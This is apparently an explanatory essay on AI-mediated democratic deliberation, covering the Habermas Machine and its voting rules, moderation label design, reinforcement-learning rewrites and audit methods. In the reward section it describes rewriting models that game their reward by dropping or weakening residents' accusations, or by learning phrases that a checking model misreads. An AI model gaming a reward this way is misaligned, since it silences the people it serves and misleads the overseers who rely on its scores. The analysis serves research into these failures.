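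Google DeepMind named its Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public debate. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built it from two language models. One writes statements, and the other predicts how much each participant would agree with them. A group of about five people takes a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, through these steps:

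1. Each participant privately writes an opinion, which averages 65 words.
2. The first model writes a batch of candidate group statements based on the opinions.
3. The second model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings by the Schulze method and keeps the winner. It repeats this to get several winners.
5. The participants rank those winners themselves, and the Schulze method picks one.
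6. Each participant privately writes a critique of it. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements, and the participants rank those.
7. The participants choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The Schulze method compares statements two at a time, and a statement that beats every other one wins. If the results go in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method compares chains of victories and measures each chain by its narrowest win. It appealed to the designers because near-identical statements don't split the vote.

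*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes candidate statements in batches of 16. Participants rank only the winners of four batches, so they never see most of the candidates. A statement that contains the resident's accusation can lose a simulated election before any human has read it.

### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In 75 groups, one member acted as the mediator. This person had some training and was promised a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings of whether the statements included the minority's view did not differ significantly.

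Participants also preferred the revised statements to the first ones, by 64–68% across three sets of groups. Group members agreed with each other more after the process, which didn't happen in groups that only read and rated each other's opinions. A sample of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population produced similar results.

To find out whose views the statements reflected, Tessler and colleagues placed every opinion and every group statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then modelled a group statement's position *g* as a mixture of the minority's position and the majority's:

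$$g = w\,o_{\text{minority}} + (1-w)\,o_{\text{majority}}$$

Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their weight *w* in the first statements was also 0.29, and it rose to 0.36 after the critiques. So the statements didn't simply reflect the majority's views, and people who objected to a draft had some effect on the next one.

That is encouraging, but the line only measures which side a statement leans towards. "The supply should have been suspended" leans towards the parents but blames nobody. The researchers also screened their questions to reduce the risk of offensive comments, so the results are little guide to how the machine would handle an accusation.

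### Five participants and three statements

Suppose the water consultation puts five people in a group, and they have three statements to rank:

- **A:** "The officials knew the water was harmful and lied about it."
- **B:** "Communication about the water could have been better."
- **C:** "The officials approved the supply after warnings and must account for it."

Three people rank them B, C, A, perhaps because they doubt the evidence or have friends at the water authority. The other two have sick children and rank them A, C, B.

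| Vote | Result |
|---|---|
| B against A | B wins 3–2 |
| B against C | B wins 3–2 |
| C against A | C wins 3–2 |

B wins both of its pairwise votes, so the Schulze method must select it. The group endorses the only statement that contains no accusation, although two of its five members ranked it last.

A rule that protects the worst-off participant chooses the statement whose lowest ranking is highest. Three people rank A last and two rank B last, but everyone ranks C second, so this rule picks C. The rule is often called Rawlsian because John Rawls argued for judging institutions by how the worst-off fare under them.

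Both rules use the same five ballots but differ in how far they let a narrow majority disregard a strong objection. That is a moral question, even if an engineer answers it by choosing a function from a software library. The ballots also can't show which statement is true. If the lab mixed up its samples, the statement chosen under the Rawlsian rule is a false accusation.

The Rawlsian rule doesn't favour accusations as such, and one person's ranking can leave it with a tie. Suppose one of the three who prefer B is the official who signed the approval, and this official ranks C last because a formal inquiry is more dangerous to them than being called a liar. Every statement is then somebody's last choice, so the rule can't choose between them.

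A third option is to have people score the statements and choose the one with the highest average. If the three give B 6 out of 7, C 5 and A 1, while the two parents give A 7, C 6 and B 1, then C wins with an average of 5.4 against 4.0 for B. But if the three mark C down to 1, its average drops to 3.0 and B wins. The developers' follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), points out that scoring assumes one person's strength of feeling can be weighed against another's, and that it may reward people who exaggerate.

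### A veto in proportion to numbers

Chooi and colleagues object to the Schulze method because it lets a slight majority override everyone else. They note that minorities got extra weight in the experiments only on average, so no particular group is guaranteed it. They propose using the *proportional veto core*, the economist Hervé Moulin's idea of giving every group of like-minded participants veto power that grows with the group's size.

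Take a coalition *T* among *n* participants, and let *S* be the statements that every member of *T* prefers to some statement *x*. The coalition can block *x* if

$$\text{share of all candidates in } S > 1 - \frac{|T|}{n}$$

The two parents are 40% of the group, so to block B they must prefer more than 60% of the candidate statements to it. They prefer A and C, which is 67%, so they can block B. The other three people need more than 40% to block A, and they can because they prefer B and C to it. Nobody can block C, because the parents prefer only A to it and the other three prefer only B, and one statement out of three isn't enough for either group.

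This rule handles the hostile official better. To block C alone, one person out of five would have to prefer more than 80% of the statements to it, which is impossible when there are only three. The official and the other two people who prefer B still agree only that B is better than C, so they can't block C together either. C remains the only statement that nobody can block.

However, the veto depends on what else the model has written, so the result can flip without anybody changing their mind. Suppose the model produces ten candidates, eight of which are versions of B. The three now prefer 80% of the candidates to C and can block it easily. The parents prefer only A and C, or 20% of the candidates, to the best version of B, so they can't block it.

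Chooi and colleagues accept that the source of the candidate statements has to be broadly acceptable to the voters. They treat rarity as a sign that a statement is on the fringe, which works well when the rare statement is an insult to a minority, but badly if accusations are rare only because developers trained the model to be agreeable. Before the vote, a site that uses this rule should check the whole pool of candidates to make sure the accusation appears in more than one.

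### The cost of naming someone

B is also the vaguest of the three, and some evidence suggests that vagueness helps a statement win. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) ran a public platform where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users, and compared ten ways of turning the agents' opinions into one statement. Across ten deliberations, the Schulze winner was the most representative, but two AI judges rated it only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 on whether it was specific enough to act on. Statements from a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9.

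They explain this by saying that a statement naming an actor or a deadline takes a position some agents won't endorse. That fits the contest between B and C, but their figures support it less firmly than they suggest. They measured a statement's representativeness by how often a judge thought it suited an agent better than a plain summary did. For the specific statement, one judge put this at 26% and the other at 87%. By the second judge's ratings, being specific reduced representativeness very little. All the participants and judges in this comparison were AI systems, so we don't yet know how residents would vote.

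Low and colleagues suggest that a designer could have a model make the winning statement more specific. A consultation about wrongdoing shouldn't do this. After the vote, the model would have to decide whom to blame, and the group would appear to have accused somebody it never discussed.

### Is agreement the right aim?

Changing the voting rule doesn't help if a group shouldn't be looking for a single statement at all. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but worries about machines designed to produce consensus, including what kind of agreement they generate, whose moral views they include, and how they affect people's practical autonomy.

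All five participants might accept B, three because they think nothing much went wrong and two because they are tired of arguing. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) distinguishes agreement on a conclusion from *meta-consensus*, a shared understanding of how people's reasons lead to their preferences. A group can have either without the other. If the five understood that they disagree because three of them don't believe the warnings reached the officials, they would have made more progress than by signing B, and they would know which document to ask for.

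Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, looks for the political choices hidden in the Habermas Machine's design. One is to treat agreement as a necessary outcome, so a group that discovers irreconcilable positions counts as having failed. On this reading, the machine misrepresents Habermas, who wants participants to be open to agreement but regards consensus itself as unattainable.

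The designers also shaped the agenda. A language model generated the questions from examples they had written, and they removed the ones they thought too provocative. A consultation run this way might include a question about how the authority should communicate but none about who approved the water. Palomo Hernández grants that a group could bring its own questions to the machine. The objection to private participation is harder to avoid. Participants write only to the machine and never have to answer one another, so the official can rank the resident's accusation last without responding to it.

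Palomo Hernández also criticises the machine's standard of fairness as utilitarian. That criticism is based on a 2022 predecessor, which maximised average agreement. The 2024 machine counts rankings instead, and the five-person example shows that the two methods can give different results. The broader complaint still holds, since counting rankings is also a moral choice.

The developers' 2026 paper addresses several of these concerns, although they first presented it in April 2025, before either critique appeared. In it, Tessler and colleagues say that common ground needn't mean consensus. It can take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", or participants can accept a result as fair without agreeing with it. They regard the machine's statements as proposals that people may reject, and they say designers can replace the voting rule, for example to amplify minorities. They also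 defend private participation because people may be more candid when nobody can judge them, which is probably true of a resident who works for the water authority.

These are good answers about what such a machine could do, but a statement that sets out a disagreement still has to win the vote, and the three who prefer B may not want the disagreement mentioned. The developers also admit that seeking endorsement from very large groups might produce short, bland statements.

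Their suggested remedy is to work in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, combine the tables' statements in clusters of ten, and then combine the clusters' statements. People could inspect the statements at every stage, which is an advantage over one enormous summary. But the first stage could eliminate a grievance held by a minority. If 300 of the thousand residents accuse the officials and are spread evenly, there are three at every table. If each table voted as the group of five did, none of the 100 statements would contain the accusation, and the later stages could not restore it.

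### Minority reports, slates and a record of accusations

A *minority report* keeps B as the group's statement and prints the two parents' own text below it, much as courts publish dissenting opinions. The parents don't need anyone's permission to include the accusation. However, the label "minority view" makes it sound as though the group had decided by vote that the officials had no warnings, when whether they did is a question of fact. The authority can also quote the main statement and leave out the parents' text.

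A *slate* is a set of statements chosen so that each group of participants has one that represents it. Chooi and colleagues contrast their search for a single statement with research on slates, known as generative social choice, which can protect minorities without finding common ground within each statement. A slate of two would contain A and B, so all five participants would see their first choice published. It would keep the accusation in its strongest form but leave out C, which all five could have accepted. A slate should show how many people support each statement, or readers may assume an even split.

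A *record of unresolved accusations* lists accusations without putting them to a vote. The closest published design is in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026), which would require every draft to include a line naming the conflicts it leaves unresolved. Participants could challenge any clause that misrepresents them. To see whether a comment had any influence, the system could delete it, write the statement again and check what changed.

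Zaghouani also proposes a penalty for "erasure". For each important critique *x*, the system finds the most similar clause *c* in the draft, and the penalty grows as the similarity falls:

$$\text{Erasure} = \sum_{x} \text{importance}(x)\,\bigl(1 - \max_{c}\,\text{similarity}(c,x)\bigr)$$

As with reworded comments, a high similarity can hide a missing charge, so comparing the parts of the accusation would be safer here too.

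| Remedy | Result for the five participants | Support for it |
|---|---|---|
| Critiques and revision | B may move towards C, but three people can still outvote two | Trials with people, on screened questions (Tessler and colleagues) |
| Proportional veto | C, if the candidates are varied enough | Proofs and tests on simulated voters (Chooi and colleagues) |
| Minority report | B, with the parents' text below it | Long use in courts; not part of the Habermas Machine trials |
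| Slate | A and B together | Mathematical guarantees of representation; not part of the Habermas Machine trials |
| Record of accusations | Any statement, with the accusation listed separately | A proposed design without results (Zaghouani) |

The strongest evidence therefore belongs to the remedy that guarantees the parents least. A record has no trial behind it, but it suits accusations better than the others do because it doesn't ask people to vote on a fact. It also works alongside any voting rule. For the water consultation, an entry could read:

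> Two of the five participants say that officials approved the supply after receiving warnings. The other three did not endorse this. The test results and the approval form would help settle the question. The authority has not yet replied.

Before adding an accusation to the record, the mediator should apply the same test it uses for comments, which keeps out threats and attacks on identity. It should identify junior staff by role, not by name. The entry should include space for the officials to respond. If an independent inquiry refutes the accusation, the entry should show that as prominently as the accusation itself. The people who made the accusation should approve the wording before publication, in case the model has softened it.

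## Training the model to make the distinction

A better prompt may not be enough to stop a model from softening accusations. When Yue and Vance told Claude Haiku 5.5 that addressing someone isn't toxic in itself, its bias grew. A developer can also train the model on labelled comments or reward some outputs over others, but both methods can teach it the wrong lesson.

### What a single label teaches

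Suppose raters mark two comments as toxic: "You are liars and cowards" and "With respect, families who came here as refugees should have no say in how we run our water." The model learns to give both a high score, and the labels don't show that only the second is intolerant. If most of the toxic examples are rude, the model can get most of them right by detecting rudeness. Moving the threshold afterwards won't separate rude comments from intolerant ones, because the model gives each comment only one score. A model trained on separate labels for incivility and intolerance can score each one, so a site can act on intolerance alone.

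For *It's Not Just Hate* (2022), Bianchi, Hills and colleagues built an early dataset of this kind from 40,136 British and American tweets about immigration. Trained students labelled four kinds of incivility (profanity, insults, outrage and character assassination) and two of intolerance (discrimination and hostility). The best model trained on these labels reached an average F1 score of 0.77. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses examples or flags tweets incorrectly. The team used Perspective to find additional toxic tweets for about 60% of the sample. Because Perspective responds mainly to rude wording, politely intolerant tweets may be scarce in the data.

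Herrmann and colleagues made a more direct comparison in their meme study, training two open image-and-text models on either the original "hateful" label or separate labels for incivility and intolerance.

| Model | Trained to detect | Harmful memes missed | Acceptable memes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | Hatefulness | 75% | 1% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | Intolerance | 52% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Hatefulness | 58% | 4% |
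| Qwen2.5-VL | Intolerance | 36% | 9% |

Separate labels greatly reduced the misses but increased the false positives, so they made the models less lenient overall. That suits a platform that misses too much hate, but it is less clearly an improvement for a consultation whose organizers worry about silencing residents, especially since the rates don't show how many of the wrongly flagged memes were merely rude.

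Training on all three labels together gave the best test results, with Qwen identifying intolerance correctly 81% of the time, up from 76%. But when Herrmann and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds, Qwen's average accuracy on validation data was 69% with all three labels and 76% with the two separate ones. They attribute the instability mainly to a few runs that produced unusable answers, but a developer should still repeat the training before relying on the gain.

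The definition of a single label also affects how badly it confuses a model. The "hateful" label matched the new intolerance label for 89% of memes, so it captured tone much less than "toxic" does. However, only 35% of the memes in the political intolerance category had been labelled hateful.

Neither dataset has a label for a legitimate accusation. Bianchi and colleagues classify outrage as incivility, and Herrmann and colleagues do so with "aspersions", which include attacks on an institution's credibility or moral standing. "The water authority covered this up" could therefore count as uncivil even though it contains no rude words. This matters on the many sites that remove comments for incivility. Under the meme guidelines, calls for the "elimination of political actors" also count as intolerance, and a hasty rater might apply that to "Sack everyone who signed the approval."

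A mediator therefore also needs labels for whether a comment accuses someone of an act, whether it gives grounds that others can check, and whether it contains a threat or an attack on identity. The five-step procedure can supply these labels. *The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) is a partial precedent. It contains 11,503 German passages and marks those that use moral values to support a demand. In these passages, annotators labelled the value, the demand, and the people who make it, receive it or benefit from it.

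Language models were good at stating the demands, earning an average of 4.27 out of 5 from human judges. They were worse at detecting whether a passage moralised. They labelled 59% of 150 test passages as moralising, compared with 38% for the expert annotators, and words such as "duty" or "responsibility" often led to errors. The scheme also doesn't record what the accused person knew or did, so a developer would have to add this information, which matters most in the water comment.

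### When raters disagree

More precise labels don't guarantee that raters will agree. For *PerspectiveMod*, Vecchi, Falk and colleagues (2025) asked five experts and a larger group of crowdworkers whether each of 225 comments from a civic consultation site and a Reddit debating forum needed moderation, and why. The experts agreed little more than they would have by chance (Fleiss' kappa of 0.055). They wanted to moderate fewer than 30% of the comments, while some crowdworkers wanted to moderate up to 90%.

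"Moderation" included helping people improve a comment, so the disagreements weren't only about removal. The question was broad enough for each person to answer according to their own idea of the job. Bianchi and colleagues trained their students on narrower categories until agreement reached at least 0.68 on a comparable scale. Different comments and more training explain some of that gap, but "Does this accuse someone of a specific act?" is probably a better starting question than "Should we step in?"

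Some disagreement will remain, and the usual remedy is a majority vote. Suppose ten people rate comments for the water consultation. Seven come from a general pool, and three live in the affected district, where many families arrived as refugees.

| Comment | General raters who call it abusive | District raters who call it abusive | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original water comment | 6 of 7 | 0 of 3 | Abusive, 6–4 |
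| Refugees "should have no say" | 1 of 7 | 3 of 3 | Acceptable, 6–4 |
| Accusation with a threat | 7 of 7 | 3 of 3 | Abusive, 10–0 |

The district raters always agree with each other. They accept an angry accusation but reject polite exclusion and threats. A model trained on the majority verdicts learns to judge the water comment and the remark about refugees the opposite way, and its training data contains no record of the district raters' judgments.

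Keeping the proportions (0.6, 0.4 and 1.0) records that people disagreed but not who disagreed, so 0.6 could mean a split between two groups or ten people who all found the case difficult.

A developer who keeps each rater's label can train the model to predict each group's ratings separately. For the water comment, it would predict 0.86 for the general raters and 0 for the district. If the two groups get equal weight, the water comment averages 0.43 and the refugee comment 0.57. With a threshold of 0.5, both verdicts reverse the majority's. The weighting changed the results even though the votes stayed the same, so the site should decide openly how to weight the groups.

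A consistent minority can be wrong. The three raters could be the officials' relatives, who call every accusation abusive. Choosing which groups to model is also hard. In Vecchi and colleagues' data, no single fact about the crowdworkers, including their demographics, strongly predicted how readily they moderated. Their values made some difference to how they reacted to particular comments. People who said they valued diverse perspectives were *more* likely to want emotional comments moderated, so a site that recruits raters for their open-mindedness might end up with a model that is harsher on anger. Knowledge of the place or dialect seems a better reason to give a group its own prediction.

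Bianchi and colleagues had annotators discuss every disagreement until they settled on a label, rather than vote. This lets someone who knows the context explain it to the others, but it can also let the most confident person win, as in the jury studies Sanders cites. The discussions sometimes produced a label that nobody had originally chosen, so it helps that the team also released the individual labels.

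### How a reward can remove an accusation

A model can learn to judge comments from labeled examples, but training it to rewrite them is harder because a comment has no single correct rewrite. A common solution is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces drafts, a formula scores them, and training makes drafts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback*, used this method to make arguments from online debates more "appropriate". Other models supplied the scores. One measured the similarity (*sim*) between the draft and the original. A classifier trained on human labels judged how appropriate the draft was (*app*), marking it down for excessive emotion, lack of openness to discussion or unclear reasoning, among other flaws. With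 *w* as the weight on appropriateness, the reward for a draft was

$$r = w \cdot \text{app} + (1-w) \cdot \text{sim}$$

The team trained four versions, with *w* set to 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 1. (The published formula applies this weight to similarity, but the names and results of the four versions make sense only if the weight applies to appropriateness.) They also subtracted a small penalty when the model's choices moved too far from those of the starting model.

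Consider again the careful and evasive rewrites of the water comment. The careful one keeps the charge that the officials knowingly approved harmful water and lied about it, while the evasive one says only that "concerns were raised" and hopes for better communication. Suppose the careful draft scores 0.85 for similarity and 0.30 for appropriateness, because it is still angry and leaves little room for discussion. The evasive one gets 0.45 and 0.95. Ignoring the penalty, the rewards are:

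| Weight on appropriateness | Careful draft | Evasive draft |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

The evasive draft scores higher at every weight the team used. The careful draft would score higher only if *w* were below about 0.38. These scores are invented, but the published examples include a real case. Its author argued that members of the Bush administration should face prosecution, called the president a "dumb Texan", and wanted him and Tony Blair tried for war crimes and then executed or imprisoned. The version with *w* = 0.4 changed almost nothing. All three versions with higher weights removed the accusation against Bush and focused mainly on Germany's invasion of Poland, keeping the author's incorrect date of 1932.

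In *Polite with AI*, an article from the L3S research centre in Hanover, Ziegenbein describes the goal as defusing arguments "while preserving their message". But the reward measures overall similarity to the original rather than whether the message is preserved, and removing an accusation may barely lower that similarity.

Readers' preferences wouldn't have corrected this. When people ranked six rewrites of each argument, including one by a human, the version trained only for appropriateness ranked best, averaging 1.89, and the version that stayed closest to the original ranked last, averaging 5.15. The judges were readers, not the arguments' writers. Ziegenbein and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they put readers first because offensive content may harm them. When the argument is a complaint against officials, that choice would wrongly favour the officials, who are among its readers,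 over the person complaining.

A newer system, presented in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth, 2026), gives authors more control by suggesting separate edits that they can accept or refuse one at a time. Training rewarded an edit only if it kept the sentence similar enough in meaning, kept it fluent, and changed it in the way human editors typically change text. About 67% of the trained model's edits met all three conditions, up from 54% before training.

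When the team ran the system on its own output for 11 rounds, each edit stayed close to the sentence it changed, but the whole argument drifted from the original. Its similarity score fell by 0.24 between the first round and the last. Human judges still put the final version first in 82% of rankings. A site that uses such a tool should compare each new draft with the resident's original and stop after one round unless the resident asks for more. The team warns that automated editing could become "tone policing" and recommends that writers review every change.

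### Rewarding the claims that survive

A developer could add a score for *retained claims*, the share of the accusation's six parts (from who acted to what the resident demands) that remain in the draft. The careful draft keeps all six, including the demand that the officials answer for what they did, which both the original and the draft only imply. If appropriateness, similarity and retained claims each counted for a third, the careful draft would score 0.72 and the evasive draft 0.47.

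That fixes the example, but a draft could still trade one claim for better manners. Suppose another draft drops only "you knew" and scores 0.80 for both appropriateness and similarity. It keeps five of the six parts, so its total is 0.81, and it beats the careful draft by leaving out the most serious allegation. It would be safer to make the essential claims a condition of getting any reward:

$$R = g \cdot \bigl[w \cdot \text{app} + (1-w) \cdot \text{sim}\bigr]$$

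Here *g* is 1 if the draft keeps who acted, what they knew, what they did and the harm, and adds no accusation of its own. Otherwise *g* is 0. The three checks in the 2026 system work in a similar way, but none of them tests for accusations. The condition should apply only to the accusation, so that a rewrite can still remove a threat or an address.

A model under training will exploit weaknesses in such a check. It might keep the words of a charge but weaken it, as in "Some people feel that you knew", or move it to the end of a long paragraph about how hard the officials' job is. If another model does the checking, the rewriter may learn to use phrases that the checker misreads, such as "the approval" for "you signed it off". The checker can also summarise the original too vaguely. Almost any draft will keep a claim like "the resident is worried about water quality". People should therefore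 read a sample of high-scoring drafts during training, particularly those whose appropriateness score rose sharply.

The reward could also favor rewrites that keep the anger. *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,556 Chinese comments and dialogues with rewrites that remove the abuse but keep the emotion. The researchers excluded hate speech and attacks on identity as unsuitable for rewriting. A language model wrote the first drafts, and for the examples that survived this stage, annotators accepted 482 drafts unchanged and corrected 1,085.

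When the team tested 17 models on the same task, a classifier judged between 5% and 22% of each model's rewrites to be polite, which was a failure because the originals were angry or sarcastic. OpenAI's o1 had the fewest polite rewrites, but the classifier judged 39% of its rewrites still toxic. Examples like these could train a score for preserved emotion, but that score would also need the check on claims, because a rewrite like "I am absolutely furious about the water" keeps the anger without accusing anyone.

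### Recognising harm but not endorsing action

A model may understand an accusation and still hold back from the conclusion that follows from it. In *Recognition Without Authorization*, a study of relationship advice, van Nuenen (2026) gave 11,565 Reddit posts to four inexpensive models from Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, and compared their advice with the highest-voted human reply. One measure was the "leave ratio", the share of words about leaving or staying that were about leaving.

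On 153 posts, at least 70% of the human replies used language about leaving, usually because of abuse, infidelity or danger. The top replies to these posts had a leave ratio of 0.87, while the models' ratios ranged from 0.34 to 0.57. Recognising harm changed the models' advice only modestly. Their average ratio was 0.39 on the 891 posts that all four had classified as involving harm, compared with 0.28 on posts where none of them saw harm. The human ratio on those 891 posts was 0.64, so failure to notice the harm doesn't explain the gap.

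The models' caution may be wise. Reddit users hear one side of a story, they upvote certainty, and nobody checks whether the person can afford to leave. Van Nuenen uses the forum as a comparison, not as a standard of good advice. The word counts are a crude measure, and larger models may behave differently. Safety training is a plausible cause of the caution, but the study can't separate its effect from other influences.

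Whether the restraint would carry over to mediation depends on whose view the model is expressing. A mediator writing in its own voice is mostly right to show restraint. It has heard only the resident's side, so it shouldn't announce that the officials must resign. But a resident who writes "Resign" has already decided what to demand. If the mediator turns this into "I would welcome an open conversation", it has applied its own caution to the resident's demand.

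The models also often told people to consider their partner's perspective. Mistral's model did this 32 times as often as the human replies did, and OpenAI's did it 10 times as often. This habit would be just as harmful in a mediator. The equivalent in a rewritten complaint would be a line about the difficult choices that officials face.

No experiment here shows that a model's restraint in giving advice causes it to weaken accusations in mediation. The war-crimes rewrites also lost their demand, but the reward for appropriateness could explain that. A developer could test for this by giving a model the same complaint twice, asking once what should happen to the officials and once what the resident wants to happen. A good mediator would decline the first request and report the demand in full for the second. Training examples should include both tasks, because training a model only to report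 demands boldly may also make it bolder with its own verdicts.

Prompting alone may not be enough. When van Nuenen asked the models to reply as a member of the forum would, the gap in recommendations to leave shrank by 38%, but the gap in giving people explicit permission to act, rather than validating their feelings, grew by 77%.

### Training on contrasting pairs

If nearly every angry comment in the training data is also baseless, a model can learn to treat anger as a sign that a comment is baseless. Contrast training tries to break such links by training the model on pairs of comments that differ in only one feature, either one that should affect its judgment or one that shouldn't. Auditors use the same kind of pairs to test models.

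Some pairs should have equal anger and different grounds:

- "You had the lab results in March and you signed it off anyway. You are liars and cowards."
- "You have poisoned us all, anyone can see it in your faces. You are liars and cowards."

The model should find checkable grounds only in the comment about the lab results. Other pairs should have equal grounds and different politics:

- "You read the inspector's warning and still cut the border patrols, and now my brother is dead."
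- "You read the inspector's warning and still let the border patrols drive without lights, and now my brother is dead."

Both comments name a document, a decision and a death, so the model should treat them alike, even though different political camps are likely to repeat them. Let *s* be the model's estimate, from 0 to 1, that a comment gives checkable grounds. Training can then add a penalty for each kind of pair:

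$$\text{different grounds: } \max\bigl(0,\; 0.5 - (s_{\text{grounded}} - s_{\text{baseless}})\bigr)$$

$$\text{different politics: } (s_1 - s_2)^2$$

If the model gives the comment about the lab results 0.8 and the comment paired with it 0.6, the gap is only 0.2 and the penalty is 0.3. If it gives the two border comments 0.9 and 0.6, the penalty is 0.09. A model that gave every comment zero would avoid the penalty on the political pairs, because both comments in each pair would have the same score, so training also needs the ordinary labels.

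The meme dataset that Herrmann and colleagues used has a related design. It includes "benign confounders", so neither the picture nor the caption alone is enough to identify hate. This discourages shortcuts, but the models still missed some hateful memes. It also isn't evidence that the same approach would teach a model about grounds.

Badly made pairs would teach the model new shortcuts. If every grounded comment mentions a lab report, the model may learn to look for the word "lab" and penalise the father who knows only that his son is ill. The grounds should include first-hand experience, and some of the baseless comments should mention documents unrelated to the charge. People from different political camps should write the political pairs and confirm that the grounds are equal.

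| Part of the training | Tested | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Separate incivility and intolerance labels, on tweets and memes | A label for checkable grounds |
| Disagreement | How raters differ, on 225 comments | A mediator that predicts groups of raters separately |
| Reward | Appropriateness and similarity, judged by readers | A condition that essential claims survive, judged by the comment's author |
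| Contrast | Memes with benign confounders | Pairs that vary grounds or politics |

A developer with a limited budget should start with the classifier rather than the rewriter, because the classifier's mistakes are easier to correct. If the classifier wrongly labels a comment as groundless, the mediator asks the resident an unnecessary question while the comment stays up. If the rewriter learns to increase its reward by weakening accusations, the weakened comments appear under residents' own names, and some residents won't notice the change.

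## Auditing the mediator

Once a mediator is running, somebody has to check how it treats real accusations. Usually people label a sample of comments, and an auditor counts how often the mediator matches their labels. This exposes a mediator that makes mistakes on all kinds of comments, but it can miss one whose mistakes fall mainly on people with complaints.

### What an agreement score leaves out

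Auditors often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the share of comments on which the judges agree, and *p_e* is the share on which they would agree if each flagged as many comments as they actually did but chose them at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

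Suppose reviewers label 1,000 comments from the water consultation and find that 100 break the rule. The mediator flags 80 of these and wrongly flags 40 of the 900 acceptable comments. It agrees with the reviewers on 94% of comments, and kappa is 0.69, which looks respectable. Half of the acceptable comments criticise the water authority and half defend it. The 40 wrongly flagged comments could be split evenly between the two groups, or they could all be critical of the authority. Kappa would be 0.69 in both cases, because its formula uses only the totals across both groups.

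Yue and Vance prove a general version of this for patterns such as the change in toxicity from one reply level to the next. They fix the human labels and the numbers of right and wrong flags, which also fixes kappa, and work out which patterns a labeler could still report. Moving a wrong flag from an opening comment to a late reply keeps the totals the same but makes late replies look more toxic. Putting as many flags as possible on the latest replies gives the steepest rise, putting them on the earliest comments gives the steepest fall, and moving them one at a time produces almost everything in between. In the news comments, a labeler with a kappa of 0.9 that flagged as many comments as the crowd could report anything from a fall of 1.30 percentage points per level to a rise of 1.65. The crowd's labels showed a fall of 0.12 points per level.

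Agreement with human labels is useful to an auditor. In six of the seven datasets, labelers that agreed better with people tended to distort the trend less. None with a kappa of 0.6 or more reversed a pattern or created a statistically significant one that was absent from the human labels. But when seven language models each flagged about as many comments as the crowd did, the two that agreed best with the crowd distorted the trend most. A low kappa is therefore a good reason to reject a mediator, but an auditor needs more evidence than a high kappa to trust one.

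Correcting for the mediator's overall error rates doesn't solve the problem either. The standard correction takes the share of toxic comments the model catches, subtracts the share of non-toxic comments it flags, and divides the reported trend by the result. This works if mistakes are spread evenly, but Claude Haiku's weren't, and the correction more than doubled its false rise, from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level.

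It is more useful to look only at comments that people judged acceptable. Yue and Vance call the pattern of flags on these comments a *placebo statistic* because it should show no effect if the model's mistakes are unrelated to a comment's position. Haiku's flags on non-toxic comments rose by 1.02 points per level, compared with 0.01 for a single human rater. An auditor of the water consultation could compare flags on acceptable comments from the authority's critics and defenders, but would need people to label enough comments from both groups.

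### Choosing which comments people label

Threadsafe, Yue and Vance's method, estimates what people would have found if they had labelled every comment. It works in five steps:

1. The model under audit and several cheaper classifiers score every comment.
2. People label a pilot sample, which uses a tenth of the labelling budget and covers a range of scores and reply depths.
3. A statistical model learns to predict the human label from the scores and from the comment's place in the conversation.
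4. People label the rest of the sample in four waves. A comment is more likely to enter the sample if it could change the result a lot and its predicted label is uncertain. The predictions improve after each wave.
5. The method adds up the predictions for all comments and corrects the total with the human labels.

Leaving the pilot aside, the estimate is

$$\hat{t} = \sum_{\text{all}} b_i\,p_i + \sum_{\text{labelled}} \frac{b_i\,(Z_i - p_i)}{\pi_i}$$

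where *b* is a comment's weight in the result, *p* the predicted probability that people would call it toxic, *Z* their actual verdict (1 or 0), and *π* the comment's chance of entering the sample. If a comment had a prediction of 0.2 and a one-in-ten chance of selection, and people call it toxic, then the prediction was 0.8 too low. The method counts that error ten times, because nine in ten comments with the same chance of selection go unread. Averaged over all the samples it could have drawn, the corrections cancel the prediction errors exactly. A bad model, or even one that someone designed to mislead the audit, makes the estimate less precise but can't bias it.

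The method also chooses at least a tenth of the comments in each wave uniformly at random. Otherwise it might rarely select comments whose predictions were confident but wrong.

Yue and Vance tested Threadsafe on datasets in which people had already labelled every comment, so they knew the right answers. They simulated 500 audits for each combination of labeller, dataset and budget. A 95% interval should contain the right answer in 95% of audits. With 1,000 to 8,000 labels, Threadsafe's intervals contained it in 94.9% of audits on average, and in 91.6% for the worst combination. The average was the same with 250 labels. PPI++, an existing method that samples uniformly, averaged 89.1% with 250 labels and fell as low as 54.6%.

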